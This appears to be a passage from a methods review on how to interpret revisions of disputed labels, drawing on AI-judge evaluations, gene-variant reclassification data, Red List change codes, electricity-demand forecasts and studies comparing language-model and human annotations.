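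*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used such a design to check automatic labels for 100 attempts by AI systems to complete e-commerce tasks. Three people from a pool of six judged each attempt. They first decided whether the system had completed the task and whether it had noticed and investigated an error in its data. After they submitted their answers, the interface locked those answers and showed the automatic labels with the reasons for each. They then marked whether they agreed.

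| | Blind majority matched the automatic label | Individual responses agreeing after the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 76 of 100 | 252 of 300 (84%) |
| Noticed the error | 87 of 100 | 267 of 300 (89%) |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, since one counts majority votes and the other individual responses. The researchers treat the blind results as the main test because seeing the reasons may have influenced the later results. In 22 of the 24 disagreements about whether the task was completed, the human majority had accepted an answer that the automatic judge rejected. The judge required support for every important claim, while people sometimes accepted an answer that was broadly right. Someone who later agreed with the judge may have noticed an unsupported claim or just found the stricter standard reasonable. Asking for a new label and a reason for any change would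 have made it clearer which had happened.

People don't always copy the model in a second stage. In *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026), one person labeled the main argument in 40 public comments on a US food-assistance rule. The person then saw labels from four language models, with supporting quotations, and could keep the first label, adopt one of the models' or write a new one. The person's revisions often introduced an interpretation that none of the models had suggested. Seeing the models' labels seems to have prompted this person to reconsider the comments. With one person and 40 comments, the study can't show how common this is.

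Keeping both answers also lets other researchers redo the analysis. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026), a study of whether chatbots still follow earlier instructions, stored its later rulings beside the original blind ratings and treated the blind ratings as primary. The rule for settling disagreements used much the same test as the automatic detector under evaluation, so the later rulings were bound to favour the detector.

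Researchers could plant errors, as Riley and colleagues did, to test whether reasons inform reassessors or persuade them. On items with known answers, they could show some reassessors a wrong label with an equally fluent justification and count how many change a correct blind answer. They could also require anyone who changes an answer to quote the words that changed their mind, then ask someone who has seen neither label whether those words support the change.

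### Using another model as the reassessor

A model can judge thousands of items without seeing anyone's answers, but it can still share the first model's mistakes, as described earlier. Thakur and colleagues also gave their 537 disputed items to another language model, Llama 3.1. On the topics that people had judged from scratch, Llama's agreement with GPT-4o, after allowing for chance, was 0.60, compared with only 0.29 for the independent person. Using Llama as the reassessor would have made GPT-4o look much better than the independent person's judgements did.

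*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) gives the risk of shared blind spots as a reason for using human annotators to test AI judges.

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) used a stronger model to re-examine disputed grades. Three cheap models graded 1,000 proofs of problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof passed if all three gave it at least 6 out of 7. This verdict differed from a human expert's on 121 proofs. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 grade 40 of these without seeing any of the earlier grades.

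| | Sided with the human | Sided with the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judges passed the proof, human failed it | 15 | 10 |
| Judges failed the proof, human passed it | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 22 | 18 |

GPT-5.5 sided with the human slightly more often, but a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 64 percent of the time. The sample also included more than half of the proofs that only the judges had passed, but just a fifth of those that only the human had passed. After weighting for this, the estimate is that GPT-5.5 would side with the human on about 52 percent of all 121 disputes.

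Some of the disputes came from the grading scale. The judges' instructions allowed only scores of 0, 1, 6 or 7, while the human could also give 2 to 5. Of the 45 proofs that only the judges passed, 32 had a human score of 4 or 5. A judge that found such a proof mostly right had to choose between 1, which is too low, and 6, which is a pass. GPT-5.5 had the same instructions, so it had the same problem. When it agreed with the human that one of these proofs should fail, it gave the proof 0 or 1, much lower than the human's score. Its explanations often depended on a question of standards, such as whether a proof may cite a well-known theorem without proving it.

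Even a large, lopsided result would be hard to interpret without knowing how many mistakes GPT-5.5 shares with the judges. Suppose GPT-5.5 sides with the judges on 90 percent of the disputes where they are right. The next table shows how often the judges would have to be right to produce the observed 18 out of 40.

| Share of the judges' mistakes that GPT-5.5 repeats | Share of disputes on which the judges were right |
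|---|---|
| 10% | 44% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 40% | 10% |

The more mistakes the models share, the weaker the evidence when GPT-5.5 agrees with the judges. Its agreement with the human is weakened less, since a shared mistake would have made it agree with the judges instead. In the last row, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.4, or about 2.3, when it agrees with the judges, and 0.6 / 0.1, or 6, when it agrees with the human.

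## What if the evidence, the standard or the case itself has changed?

If any of these has changed, a revision doesn't necessarily mean that the first rater made a mistake. Suppose that in March a coder reads a web page about a trade fair and marks it "not commercial", then rereads it in June and marks it "commercial". There are four possible reasons for the change.

| Reason | What might have happened | Was the first rater at fault? |
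|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | In March, the coder skipped a paragraph about sales | Yes |
| New evidence | In May, the organiser revealed that the fair's purpose was to sell machinery | No |
| New rules | In April, the project leader added trade fairs to the definition of "commercial" | No |
| A changed item | In May, the organiser added a price list to the page | No |

If the label changed because of new evidence, the March label was false but may have been reasonable. If the rules or the page changed, both labels can be right.

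### How laboratories classify gene variants

Genetics has unusually good data on such changes. A gene variant is a difference from the usual DNA sequence. Most variants are harmless, but some cause disease, and laboratories have to judge which. Under US professional guidelines from 2015, they use five categories:

- **Pathogenic:** the variant causes disease.
- **Likely pathogenic:** the laboratory is more than 90 percent certain that it does.
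- **Uncertain significance:** the evidence is too weak or too mixed to decide.
- **Likely benign:** the laboratory is more than 90 percent certain that the variant is harmless.
- **Benign:** the variant is harmless.

Harrison and Rehm (2019), in *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?*, note that many doctors treat "likely pathogenic" and "pathogenic" as the same. But a laboratory that calls 1,000 variants "likely pathogenic", each with 90 percent certainty, should expect about 100 of them to be harmless. So one harmless variant is not a sign of bad work, and it would take far more than 100 to show that the laboratory was overconfident.

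A patient's DNA stays essentially the same for life. Only its analysis and interpretation change, as *Reinterpretation, reclassification, and its downstream effects* (El Mecky, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) points out. So when a reassessment differs from the first, the usual explanation is carelessness, new evidence or new rules, rather than a change in the DNA itself.

### False but reasonable

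*ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time* (Sharo, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant in the MMAB gene. Papers from 2002 and 2006 reported finding it in two patients with a rare metabolic disease but not in healthy comparison samples. Based on these papers, an entry in ClinVar, a public US database of variant classifications, listed it as pathogenic in 2016.

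Large DNA databases have since shown that about 1 percent of the copies of this gene in people of African ancestry carry the variant. A person gets the disease only if both copies are faulty. If the variant caused the disease, about 1 in 10,000 people of African ancestry (0.01 × 0.01) would have it from this variant alone. The disease affects fewer than 1 in 50,000 newborns, and doctors have not found it to be more common in people of African ancestry. Two laboratories now call the variant benign and another calls it uncertain.

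The classification was more reasonable in 2006 than in 2016. In 2006 nobody had large databases showing how common the variant was, although the papers could have reported the ancestry of their comparison samples and did not. By 2016, one such database had been public for about a year. An unchanged rating can therefore go from reasonable to careless as the evidence that a careful rater should consult grows.

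A US lawsuit raised this question. In 2007 a laboratory found a variant in a boy with epilepsy and classified it as uncertain. The boy died of a seizure at age two. In 2015 the laboratory reclassified the variant as disease-causing, and his mother argued that the right classification in 2007 would have led doctors to choose a different drug. The 2015 revision alone can't show whether the 2007 classification was wrong. Her stronger evidence was that the variant had already been described as probably disease-causing in two papers available in 2007.

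El Mecky and colleagues, who discuss the case, add that geneticists have no agreed standard for how much evidence a classification needs, so it is hard to say when a wrong one counts as an error. In their week-long online discussion with 15 geneticists from all nine Dutch clinical laboratories, one participant likened downgrading a variant from pathogenic to uncertain to missing a mutation entirely, but called a change from uncertain to benign "an insight". The distinction makes sense, because a doctor who is given an "uncertain" result already knows that it may change.

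### What the ClinVar revisions show

Harrison and Rehm followed 571,850 classifications that laboratories submitted to ClinVar between January 2016 and July 2019. The laboratories had revised 4,501 of them, or 0.79 percent, by the end of that period. About 92 percent of the revisions moved towards more certainty, for example from "likely benign" to "benign". Only 19 moved between the benign and pathogenic sides.

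Regrouping their figures shows how few of the revisions withdrew an answer.

| What the laboratory did | Revisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Took a side after first answering "uncertain" | 2,584 | 57% |
| Kept the same side but became more or less certain | 1,625 | 36% |
| Withdrew its answer and called the variant uncertain | 273 | 6% |
| Switched sides | 19 | 0.4% |

Counting every revision as an error would give 4,501 errors. In 4,209 of these cases, the laboratory either had not taken a side before the revision or stayed on the same side. The other 292 are more likely to be errors, but new evidence or new rules could explain many of them too.

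The other 99 percent of classifications may include errors that hadn't been found. Laboratories usually reassess a variant only when they see it in another patient, when a doctor asks or when new guidelines come out, and some of the classifications were only weeks old when the study ended. The ClinVar figures don't show whether an unrevised classification was carefully reviewed and kept or hasn't been looked at since it was submitted.

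*Variant classification changes over time in the clinical molecular diagnostic laboratory setting* (Hahn, 2024), a study of hereditary cancer clinics in Ontario, reports that laboratories reassessed 23.7 percent of variants and reclassified 7.2 percent of all variants, or about 30 percent of those reassessed (7.2 / 23.7). If the rest were just as likely to change, a full review would reclassify about 30 percent of all variants, roughly four times the observed figure. The true number is probably lower, because laboratories tend to reopen the cases where they expect a change.

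The same gap affects Harrison and Rehm's attempt to check the 90 percent threshold. Laboratories had revised 796 of 36,808 "likely pathogenic" classifications: 625 to pathogenic, 165 to uncertain and six to benign or likely benign. Without the uncertain ones, 625 of 631, or 99.1 percent, proved pathogenic. If the 165 uncertain variants eventually split between pathogenic and benign in the same proportions as other uncertain variants, the figure falls to 83.8 percent, which Harrison and Rehm consider a worst case for the available data.

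Both estimates come from the 2.2 percent of classifications that changed, and these may not be typical. When a laboratory sees a variant in a second patient with the same disease, that patient prompts a review and is also evidence that the variant causes the disease, so these reviews will tend to end in an upgrade. A harmless variant that nobody sees again can stay "likely pathogenic" indefinitely.

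### What happens when someone checks every case

Researchers at a hospital in Girona, Spain, re-examined all 1,425 variants that its heart-disease unit had reported as pathogenic, likely pathogenic or uncertain between 2012 and 2021. They found that 36 percent changed category, mostly towards benign (Fernandez-Falgueras, Coll and colleagues, 2024, *The importance of variant reinterpretation in inherited cardiovascular diseases*). The results differ most from ClinVar's for variants that started as "likely pathogenic".

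| | ClinVar, 2016–2019 | Girona, every variant |
|---|---|---|
| "Likely pathogenic" classifications | 36,808 | 226 |
| Revised | 2.2% | 78% |
| Share of revisions that moved up to "pathogenic" | 79% | 15% |

Most revisions in ClinVar confirmed the laboratory's suspicion, while most in Girona weakened or reversed it. Checking every case explains only part of this difference. Many of the Girona classifications were also older, and some followed the hospital's own rules from before 2015, whereas Harrison and Rehm excluded classifications from before 2016.

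The age of the reports helps separate the causes. More than 40 percent of the variants reported up to 2017 changed category, compared with 35 percent of those from 2018 and under 5 percent of those from 2021. A careless slip made in 2021 should be about as easy to find as one made in 2012, so if carelessness were the main cause, the rate would depend little on age, unless the hospital had become much more careful. But new evidence and new rules build up over time. Fernandez-Falgueras and colleagues attribute most of the downgrades to the 2015 guidelines and to new data on how common each variant is. All 198 variants that moved to "benign" were too common to cause such rare diseases.

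In Germany, Bartolomaeus, Hentschel and colleagues (2023), in *Re-evaluation and re-analysis of 152 research exomes*, reassessed 152 families five years after the first report on them. Each family had at least one child with a developmental disorder, and the first team had sequenced the children's exomes, the parts of DNA that code for proteins. The reassessment led to a medically relevant change in 28 families (18 percent). The researchers withdrew support from 11 of the 62 variants in the first report and made 12 new diagnoses.

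For eight of the 12 newly diagnosed families, the researchers still had the original list of variants. In seven of them, the right variant was already on the list, but the first team couldn't pick it out, partly because scientists had not yet linked some of the genes to disease, and partly because the team had searched only the stretches of DNA that affected relatives shared. In one large family, a girl and a boy from different branches had unrelated genetic diseases. Researchers published the link between the girl's gene and her disease only after the first report. But the first team had also assumed that one cause would explain the whole family, and it could have questioned that assumption without any new discovery.

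Other groups usually go back only to the families without a diagnosis. This study had 43 such families, and they accounted for seven of the new diagnoses. Reviewing only those families would have missed the other five diagnoses and all 11 variants that lost support. A second review can also introduce errors. The newer software failed to detect two variants that the first team had correctly reported.

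### Revision rates measure attention as well as error

People reopen an item because someone complained, because new evidence appeared or because a model flagged it. The share of all ratings that they revise is therefore a product of two things:

share revised = share reopened × share of reopened ratings that change

Suppose a human and a model each rate 1,000 items and each get 100 wrong. Reviewers recheck a random half of the human's ratings and a random 5 percent of the model's, and correct every mistake they find. They will revise about 50 of the human's ratings and five of the model's, so the human will look ten times worse even though the two are equally accurate. This imbalance can easily arise when researchers use a model to flag suspicious human labels but have no similar way to flag the model's. The resulting bias adds to the bias from checking only disagreements, described in the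 discussion of discrepant analysis.

Sharo and colleagues found a case in which the more accurate source had more revisions. They compared ClinVar with HGMD, a commercial database whose staff collect disease variants from published papers. To count false alarms, they searched the DNA of 2,504 adults who had been healthy enough to sign a consent form. They looked for people whose DNA, according to each database, should have given them one of 48 rare metabolic diseases. These diseases are so rare that the expected number of people in the group with any of them was less than one.

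| | ClinVar | HGMD |
|---|---|---|
| People the database implied were ill, 2014 | 8 | 126 |
| People the database implied were ill, 2020 | 1 | 157 |
| False alarms per 1,000 listed variants, 2020 | 0.22 | 25 |

ClinVar had fewer false alarms than HGMD, yet its classifications changed about six times as often. Counting revisions as errors would therefore have ranked the databases the wrong way round. Sharo and colleagues think ClinVar has fewer false alarms because of its revisions. By 2020, ten of the 11 ClinVar variants that had wrongly implied disease, or seemed to, had changed category. The test is limited because it counts only false alarms, not missed disease variants, and because HGMD deliberately includes doubtful variants. It is still a useful check because it doesn't depend on who chose to look again.

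Some variants in ClinVar also received more attention than others. Variants that are most common in people of European ancestry moved from a definite category to an uncertain or disputed one about twice as often as variants most common in people of African, East Asian or Latino ancestry. Sharo and colleagues suggest that more laboratories had classified the European variants, so there were more chances for disagreement. The higher rate doesn't mean that laboratories made more mistakes about those variants.

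Official guidance can create the same unevenness. The *EMQN best practice guidelines for genetic testing* in hereditary breast and ovarian cancer tell laboratories to consider a review after a set period, but only if they have seen the variant again, new information has appeared about the variant or the family, or a doctor has asked for a review. A rare variant in a family that never returns to the clinic may meet none of these conditions.

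### Scheduled reviews and recorded reasons

The remedy is to choose items for review on a schedule or at random, whether or not anyone has questioned them. For one inherited heart disease, *Genetic testing and counseling for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* notes that experts generally suggest a review every one to three years, though nobody has set a formal interval. The Dutch geneticists thought that reviewing everything regularly would be too much work, but reviewing a random sample takes less. If a laboratory reviews a random 200 of its 10,000 unrevised classifications and changes ten, it can estimate that about 5 percent of the rest would also change if reviewed, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 9 percent.

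Reviewers should also record why they changed each rating. Sharo and colleagues found that ClinVar's contributors seldom explain their classifications in detail and that HGMD rarely gives a reason for a change. *The Human Gene Mutation Database (HGMD®)*, by Stenson, Mort and colleagues (2020), lists a "retired" label for entries that HGMD no longer considers relevant. The label alone doesn't show whether an entry was wrong from the start or later research overturned it.

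Simons Searchlight, a research registry for genetic conditions that affect brain development, comes closer. Its genetic counsellors check every laboratory report that families submit, then review the uncertain variants every year. Kowanda, Smith and colleagues (2024) report in *Improvement of variant reclassification in genetic neurodevelopmental conditions* that they upgraded 89 of 351 uncertain variants (25 percent) to pathogenic or likely pathogenic and downgraded 15. They give the main reason for 87 of the upgrades.

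| Main reason for the upgrade | Variants |
|---|---|
| Tests showed that neither parent had the variant | 29 |
| The same variant turned up in other patients | 22 |
| Researchers had newly linked the gene to disease | 18 |
| The counsellors applied further criteria from the guidelines | 7 |
| The variant lay in a known trouble spot, or updated software predicted harm | 6 |
| Laboratory experiments or RNA tests showed an effect | 5 |

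Most of these reasons are new evidence. Any carelessness is probably among the seven cases where the counsellors applied further criteria, since the first laboratory might have been able to apply them too. The registry also reclassified uncertain variants more often than ClinVar's contributors did for three of the four genes that Kowanda and colleagues compared. Regular review probably helped, but so did the extra information the registry collected about parents.

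These codes record what supports the new answer, but not whether the first rater could have known it. For example, a test of the parents was new to the file, but a laboratory could perhaps have asked for one at the start. A good record therefore needs a second entry for when the evidence became available.

Conservation biologists use codes that distinguish more of the causes. The conservation organisation IUCN maintains the Red List, which ranks species by their risk of extinction. When a species changes category, assessors record whether the change is "genuine" or "non-genuine". A genuine change means that the species itself has become more or less threatened. Non-genuine changes include new information, revised criteria, a new view of which animals belong to the species, and mistakes in the previous assessment. If a rare bird moves to a safer category because surveyors discover a colony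 that had been there all along, assessors record the change as non-genuine, so that it isn't mistaken for a recovery.

Harrison and Rehm want similar information about variants. They suggest finding out which downgrades came from new evidence and which from rereading the original evidence. Researchers who have kept the original files could do this by reassessing each item in stages:

1. Give a reassessor the item, the evidence and the rules exactly as they were at the time of the first rating.
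2. Add the evidence that has appeared since.
3. Replace the old rules with the current ones.
4. If the item itself has changed, show the current version.

Suppose 20 of 100 ratings change, four at the first stage, ten when the new evidence arrives and six under the new rules. At most four of the changes could then be due to careless first ratings, and even those could be reasonable differences of opinion. The reassessor should not know how the case turned out, because hindsight can make weak early evidence look obvious. For text annotation, this means saving a copy of each document and a dated copy of the instructions. Saving them at the start takes almost no effort, but reconstructing them later may be impossible.

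### When the outcome comes in two versions

Some researchers wait for a measured outcome instead of using reassessments. But organisations also revise measured outcomes, and the choice of version can decide which method looks better. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) reports this for forecasts of electricity demand.

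Grid operators in Europe publish a forecast of the next day's demand. A provisional figure for actual demand comes out within an hour of the time it covers, and a settled figure follows up to three months later, after the operators have rechecked the meters. Kim and colleagues built a combined forecast that adjusts the operator's forecast using its past errors, and trained it on the provisional figures. They then scored the same forecasts against both the provisional and the settled figures.

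The table shows how much larger or smaller the combined forecast's average squared error was than the operator's. Negative numbers mean the combined forecast was better.

| Zone | Gap between provisional and settled figures | Scored on provisional figures | Scored on settled figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 0.6% | −57.3% | −53.2% |
| Portugal | 2.2% | −2.4% | −0.1% |
| Croatia | 2.6% | −0.3% | −0.6% |
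| Belgium | 3.2% | −0.1% | +0.2% |
| Denmark | 3.9% | −0.5% | +0.4% |
| Germany | 5.9% | −25.0% | −25.0% |
| Italy | 9.4% | −10.1% | +6.2% |

The combined forecast beat the operator's in all seven zones when scored against the provisional figures, but in only four when scored against the settled ones. The reversals in Belgium and Denmark are too small to mean much. The reversal in Italy is reliable, since it appeared in all five runs of the experiment.

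Suppose, for example, that the operator forecasts demand of 100 units and the combined forecast is 95. The provisional figure is 94, so the combined forecast is off by one unit and the operator by six. Three months later, the settled figure is 101, so the combined forecast is off by six and the operator by one. This happens because the combined forecast was fitted to the provisional figures, including their tendency to differ from the settled ones.

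Combining more forecasts doesn't remove an error they all share. If every forecast is too low by the same amount *b*, any weighted average of them is also too low by *b*, because the weights add up to 1. Likewise, combining ratings from a panel doesn't remove errors that all the raters learned from the same outdated labels.

When Kim and colleagues let the method learn from the settled figures instead, it was more accurate than the operator in all seven zones, even with a 30-day delay, and its error in Italy was 50 percent lower. Similarly, a model trained on labels made under old rules may look inaccurate when compared with labels made under new ones. Training it on the new labels would show how much of the gap comes from the rule change.

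## What have these studies found about people and models?

In three studies published between 2024 and 2026, reassessors sided with the model in 31 to 64 percent of disputes. A fourth study did not let reassessors side with the model. These shares depend on how accurate each rater was, whether the model had learned from the labels it disagreed with, and which verdicts the reassessor could give, so they don't show whether models are generally better raters than people.

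### Four studies of disputed ratings

Psychologists sometimes ask people to recall a memory in response to a cue word, then classify the memory as, for example, a single event or something that happened repeatedly. People who recall few single events tend to have more frequent episodes of depression. Mistica, Haylock and colleagues (2024), in *A natural language model to automate scoring of autobiographical memories*, trained the language model BERT to sort memories into five types, using 17,632 memories that people had already scored. When the researchers looked through the model's apparent mistakes, they sometimes agreed with the model. One of them then rescored 826 disputed memories, seeing both labels but not knowing which was the model's.

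Rahman, Pechmann and Harris (2026), in *Enhancing Detection of Message Intents in a Mobile Health Smoking-Cessation Intervention*, trained Llama-3 8B, a small model from Meta, to recognise 25 intents in messages from online support groups, such as reporting a craving or asking how to use nicotine gum. Two trained assistants had labelled each message, and an expert had resolved their disagreements. A domain expert later reviewed the labels that differed from the model's answers, without seeing those answers.

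In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate 128 studies on the health effects of PFAS, a group of synthetic chemicals. The model and two human reviewers rated each study's risk of eight kinds of bias as low, probably low, probably high or high. The model and the human consensus disagreed on 85 of 1,007 ratings, meaning one rated the risk low or probably low and the other rated it high or probably high. An expert judged those 85 again after seeing the reasons for both ratings.

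*Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings by psychiatrists and three models. The psychiatrists interviewed 101 cancer patients and scored 39 items, mostly psychiatric symptoms. The models scored the same items from transcripts. Another psychiatrist then reviewed the 904 cases in which a model and the interviewer disagreed about whether a problem was clinically significant.

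| Task and model | Disputes | Reassessor, and what they saw | Sided with the human | Sided with the model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memories, BERT | 826 | A researcher, who saw both labels without their sources | 31% | 64% | 5% |
| Smoking messages used for training, Llama-3 8B | About 150 | An expert, who saw the human label only | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| Smoking messages used for validation | About 1,100 | Same | 47% | 42% | 11% |
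| Smoking messages used for testing | About 860 | Same | 55% | 39% | 6% |
| Risk of bias, GPT-5-mini | 85 | An expert, who saw both ratings and the reasons for them | 47% | 31% | 22% (in between) |
| Distress, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 904 | A psychiatrist, who saw both ratings and the model's reasons | 66% | Not an option | 34% (ambiguous) |

The numbers of smoking messages are estimates based on how many labels the expert corrected.

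The coding scheme guaranteed that the distress figures would favor the psychiatrists, because it had no category for a mistake by the interviewer. The reviewer could only call a dispute ambiguous or say that the model had rated the problem too high or too low. The reviewer also knew which rating came from a model, but not which of the three models had given it. A second psychiatrist reviewed 150 of the disputes and largely agreed about which were ambiguous, but this doesn't test whether the interviewers were right in the others.

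### Models can learn the mistakes in their training data

The three smoking results come from the same task and the same expert, but the model was right and the human wrong in 59 percent of disputes in the training data, compared with 39 percent in the test data. The model disagreed with only 0.7 percent of the labels it had trained on, compared with about 15 percent in each of the other sets.

Training adjusts a model to reproduce the labels it is given. Wrong labels are usually harder to reproduce because they often conflict with the pattern of similar messages, so they are more likely to be among the few that still differ from the model's predictions after training.

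Rahman and colleagues split most of the messages between the training and validation sets in a way that should have left human mistakes about equally common in both. But the expert found 588 wrong labels among roughly 7,100 validation messages (8.2 percent) and only 102 among roughly 21,400 training messages (0.5 percent). If 8.2 percent of the training labels were also wrong, the review found only about 6 percent of the roughly 1,760 mistakes in that set.

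| Training labels, assuming 8.2% were wrong | Total | Model disagreed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1,760 | 102 | 1 in 17 |
| Right | 19,650 | 44 | 1 in 450 |

By these estimates, the model was about 26 times as likely to disagree with a wrong label as with a right one, so its disagreement was strong evidence of a human mistake. But the model also agreed with 94 percent of the wrong labels, so its agreement was almost no evidence that a label was right.

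Rahman and colleagues describe human errors as relatively rare, at about 3 percent of the messages in the three sets. But more than 60 percent of all the messages were training data, where most mistakes probably went undetected. In the other two sets, at least 7 or 8 percent of the labels appear to have been wrong, not counting any mistakes the model also made.

Researchers who want to find errors in training data can instead train the model on part of the data, check the rest, and rotate until every label has been checked. Mistica and colleagues did this with the memories in their dataset, holding out a different 5 percent each time. The model could still learn the scorers' habits from the rest of the data, but it couldn't memorise the labels it would be compared with.

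The missed mistakes may also explain why correcting the smoking labels had so little effect on the model. The expert had changed only about one training label in 200. After retraining on the corrected data, the model had an F1 score of 0.86 on the corrected test messages, slightly below the 0.88 it had reached without the corrections.

Correcting the test labels had a larger effect on the scores. The expert had apparently reviewed one model's disagreements, and that model's F1 score rose from 0.80 to 0.88. The score of an untrained version of Llama-3 8B rose only from 0.40 to 0.41 on the same messages. Some of the first model's gain was probably deserved, but checking only its disputes could never lower its accuracy, for the reason given in the discussion of discrepant analysis. Rahman and colleagues warn that the corrected labels may have shifted towards the model's predictions.

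### Both raters' accuracy affects the result

The share of disputes that a model gets right depends on both its own accuracy and the person's. Suppose a person and a model rate 1,000 yes-or-no items and make their mistakes independently.

| Human's error rate | Model's error rate | Disputes | Share in which the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10% | 164 | 44% |
| 8% | 4% | 114 | 68% |
| 8% | 1% | 88 | 90% |
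| 2% | 4% | 58 | 33% |

The human is equally accurate in the first three rows, but goes from being right in most disputes to one in ten. The model is equally accurate in the second and fourth rows, but the share of disputes in which it is right falls by half because the human is more careful. A figure such as 64 percent therefore describes a particular pair of raters.

The human labels in these studies also took different amounts of work. The smoking and risk-of-bias labels each started with two people and had a procedure for settling disagreements. The distress ratings came from one psychiatrist during a live interview. A model can look better simply because researchers compared it with a less thorough human procedure.

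### Disputes about rules and missing information

Many of the smoking errors involved messages that expressed two intents, and the project had rules about which to choose. If someone had quit but was struggling with cravings, the right label was "cravings", because a chatbot could then offer help with them. An annotator who chose "smoke-free" broke this rule but didn't necessarily misunderstand the message. The same answer would have been correct under a different rule, or if annotators could choose two labels.

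Differences in strictness caused many of the risk-of-bias disputes. In 75 of the 85, the model rated the risk on the high side and the reviewers rated it on the low side. When a paper left out a detail of its methods, the reviewers tended to assume the researchers had done things properly, while the model tended to treat the omission as a risk. Adam and colleagues attribute about 40 percent of conflicts to the model marking studies down for missing information. Whether missing information should count against a study is partly a question of policy, so an expert with a stricter policy could have agreed with the model more often.

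The results also varied by type of bias. The expert sided with the people in 47 percent of disputes overall, but in all six about blinding and none of the four about conflicts of interest. In the 31 disputes about how the original studies had selected their participants, the expert chose the human rating 11 times, the model's ten times and a rating in between ten times.

The list of disputes depended partly on chance. Adam and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini five times on every item, and in about 10 percent of cases it rated the same item low in some runs and high in others. That is more than the 8.4 percent of ratings disputed after the first run. Using another run would have sent a somewhat different set of cases to the expert.

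Raters may also have had different information. In the memory study, the original scorers could look at the cue word, the instructions and the person's other answers, while the model saw only the text of the memory. The model classified "swimming with turtles" as a repeated event, but a human scorer, who might have known that the instructions asked for a single event, classified it as a single one. The reassessor worked from the memory and the two labels, so the reassessment may have favoured the reading that the text alone suggested.

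In the distress study, the interviewers could hear a patient's tone and see their expression, while the models and the reviewer had only transcripts. A model could therefore give a reasonable rating for what the patient said and still differ from a psychiatrist who had noticed something the transcript didn't show. Of the disputes the reviewer called definite model errors, 43 percent were about how severe, frequent or disruptive a symptom had to be to reach a given score. Psychiatrists can also reasonably disagree about some of those cases.

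The "neither" column is hard to compare across studies because it covers different verdicts. In the memory study, it means a third label was right. The reassessor could choose a third label only after rejecting the first two, which may have kept the figure low. In the risk-of-bias study, it means a rating between the two on a scale. In the distress study, it means the transcript didn't settle the question.

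Seeing a model's reasons can also influence a reassessor, but these studies differ in too many other ways to show how much.

### otto-SR and evidence reviews

To write a systematic review, researchers search for every study on a question, decide which ones qualify, and extract their details and results. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), Christian Cao and colleagues tested otto-SR, which uses language models for these tasks. It correctly extracted 93.1 percent of 4,495 data points, compared with 79.7 percent for graduate-level human researchers. The answer key came from a blinded adjudication of the data in the original reviews.

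This is better evidence than a comparison with the original data alone, because the adjudicators could correct mistakes in that data. The 13.4-percentage-point difference means otto-SR got about 600 more data points right than the people did.

The screening comparison had a weaker standard, because it counted a decision as correct if it matched the original reviewers' decision. otto-SR found 96.7 percent of the articles that the original reviewers had included, while the human researchers found 81.7 percent. Both rejected about 98 percent of the articles those reviewers had excluded. If the reviewers had wrongly excluded a relevant study, otto-SR would have been marked wrong for including it. The results therefore show that otto-SR reproduced the original decisions better than the human researchers did, but not necessarily that it screened more accurately.

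A later part of the study gives a reason to doubt the original decisions. Cao and colleagues used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, whereas the original authors had found 64. Two people checked every discrepancy. Some of the additional studies may have been new, since the reviews were being updated, but any that the original authors had overlooked would be the kind of mistake that the screening standard treated as correct. Studies that both the original authors and otto-SR missed would not appear among the discrepancies.

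Cao and colleagues also compared otto-SR's risk-of-bias ratings with adjudicated ones. Otto-SR scored 0.98, 0.95 and 0.74 with three rating tools on Gwet's AC2, where 1 is perfect agreement. AC2 can be high even when many ratings don't match exactly. In Adam and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini scored 0.88, although only 64.5 percent of its ratings matched the human ones exactly. The measure gives partial credit for near misses, and it can stay high when most studies belong in the same category.

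Cao, in a 2026 conference abstract with the same title, describes otto-SR's performance as "superhuman", but that depends on which people it is compared with. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared data extracted by a model and checked by a person with data extracted entirely by people, for six reviews that were under way at the time. Across 9,341 items, blinded adjudicators found the first method 91.0 percent accurate and the second 89.0 percent. People working without a model were therefore about nine percentage points more accurate than the people in the otto-SR study. The two studies used different articles and may have counted mistakes differently, but a model doesn't have a 13-point advantage over every human team.

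The Gartlehner study also shows that two answers can differ without either being wrong. The two methods gave different results for 22.8 percent of the items. The first was wrong on 9.0 percent and the second on 11.0 percent, so at most 20 percent of the items had a mistake in either version. If the researchers counted disagreements and mistakes on the same items, both answers must have been acceptable for at least 2.8 percent of them, or about 260 items. The two versions might, for instance, have described the same treatment in different words.

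### When the human decision is the standard

Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, examined why people and models disagreed in six reviews of software engineering research. They attributed only five of 108 disagreements to human error. However, they knew which decision was whose, treated the human decision as the reference, and looked for reasons why the models had departed from it. The low count is therefore weak evidence that these people were far more reliable than the annotators in the smoking study.

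In 32 of the 108 cases, the main problem was an unclear boundary for a term or an abstract that left out necessary information. One model excluded a study at Volvo Trucks because it didn't count the company as part of the software industry, while the researcher counted any company that develops software. A clearer definition would have settled this without anyone having to decide who was wrong.

The number of disputes also depended on how the researchers combined the models' answers. In one review of 445 papers, they included a paper only if all three models chose it, which gave 43 papers, compared with 33 for the human. If they had used two of the models and included any paper that either one chose, they would have had 228. Most of the additional papers would have been disputes caused by a single overinclusive model.

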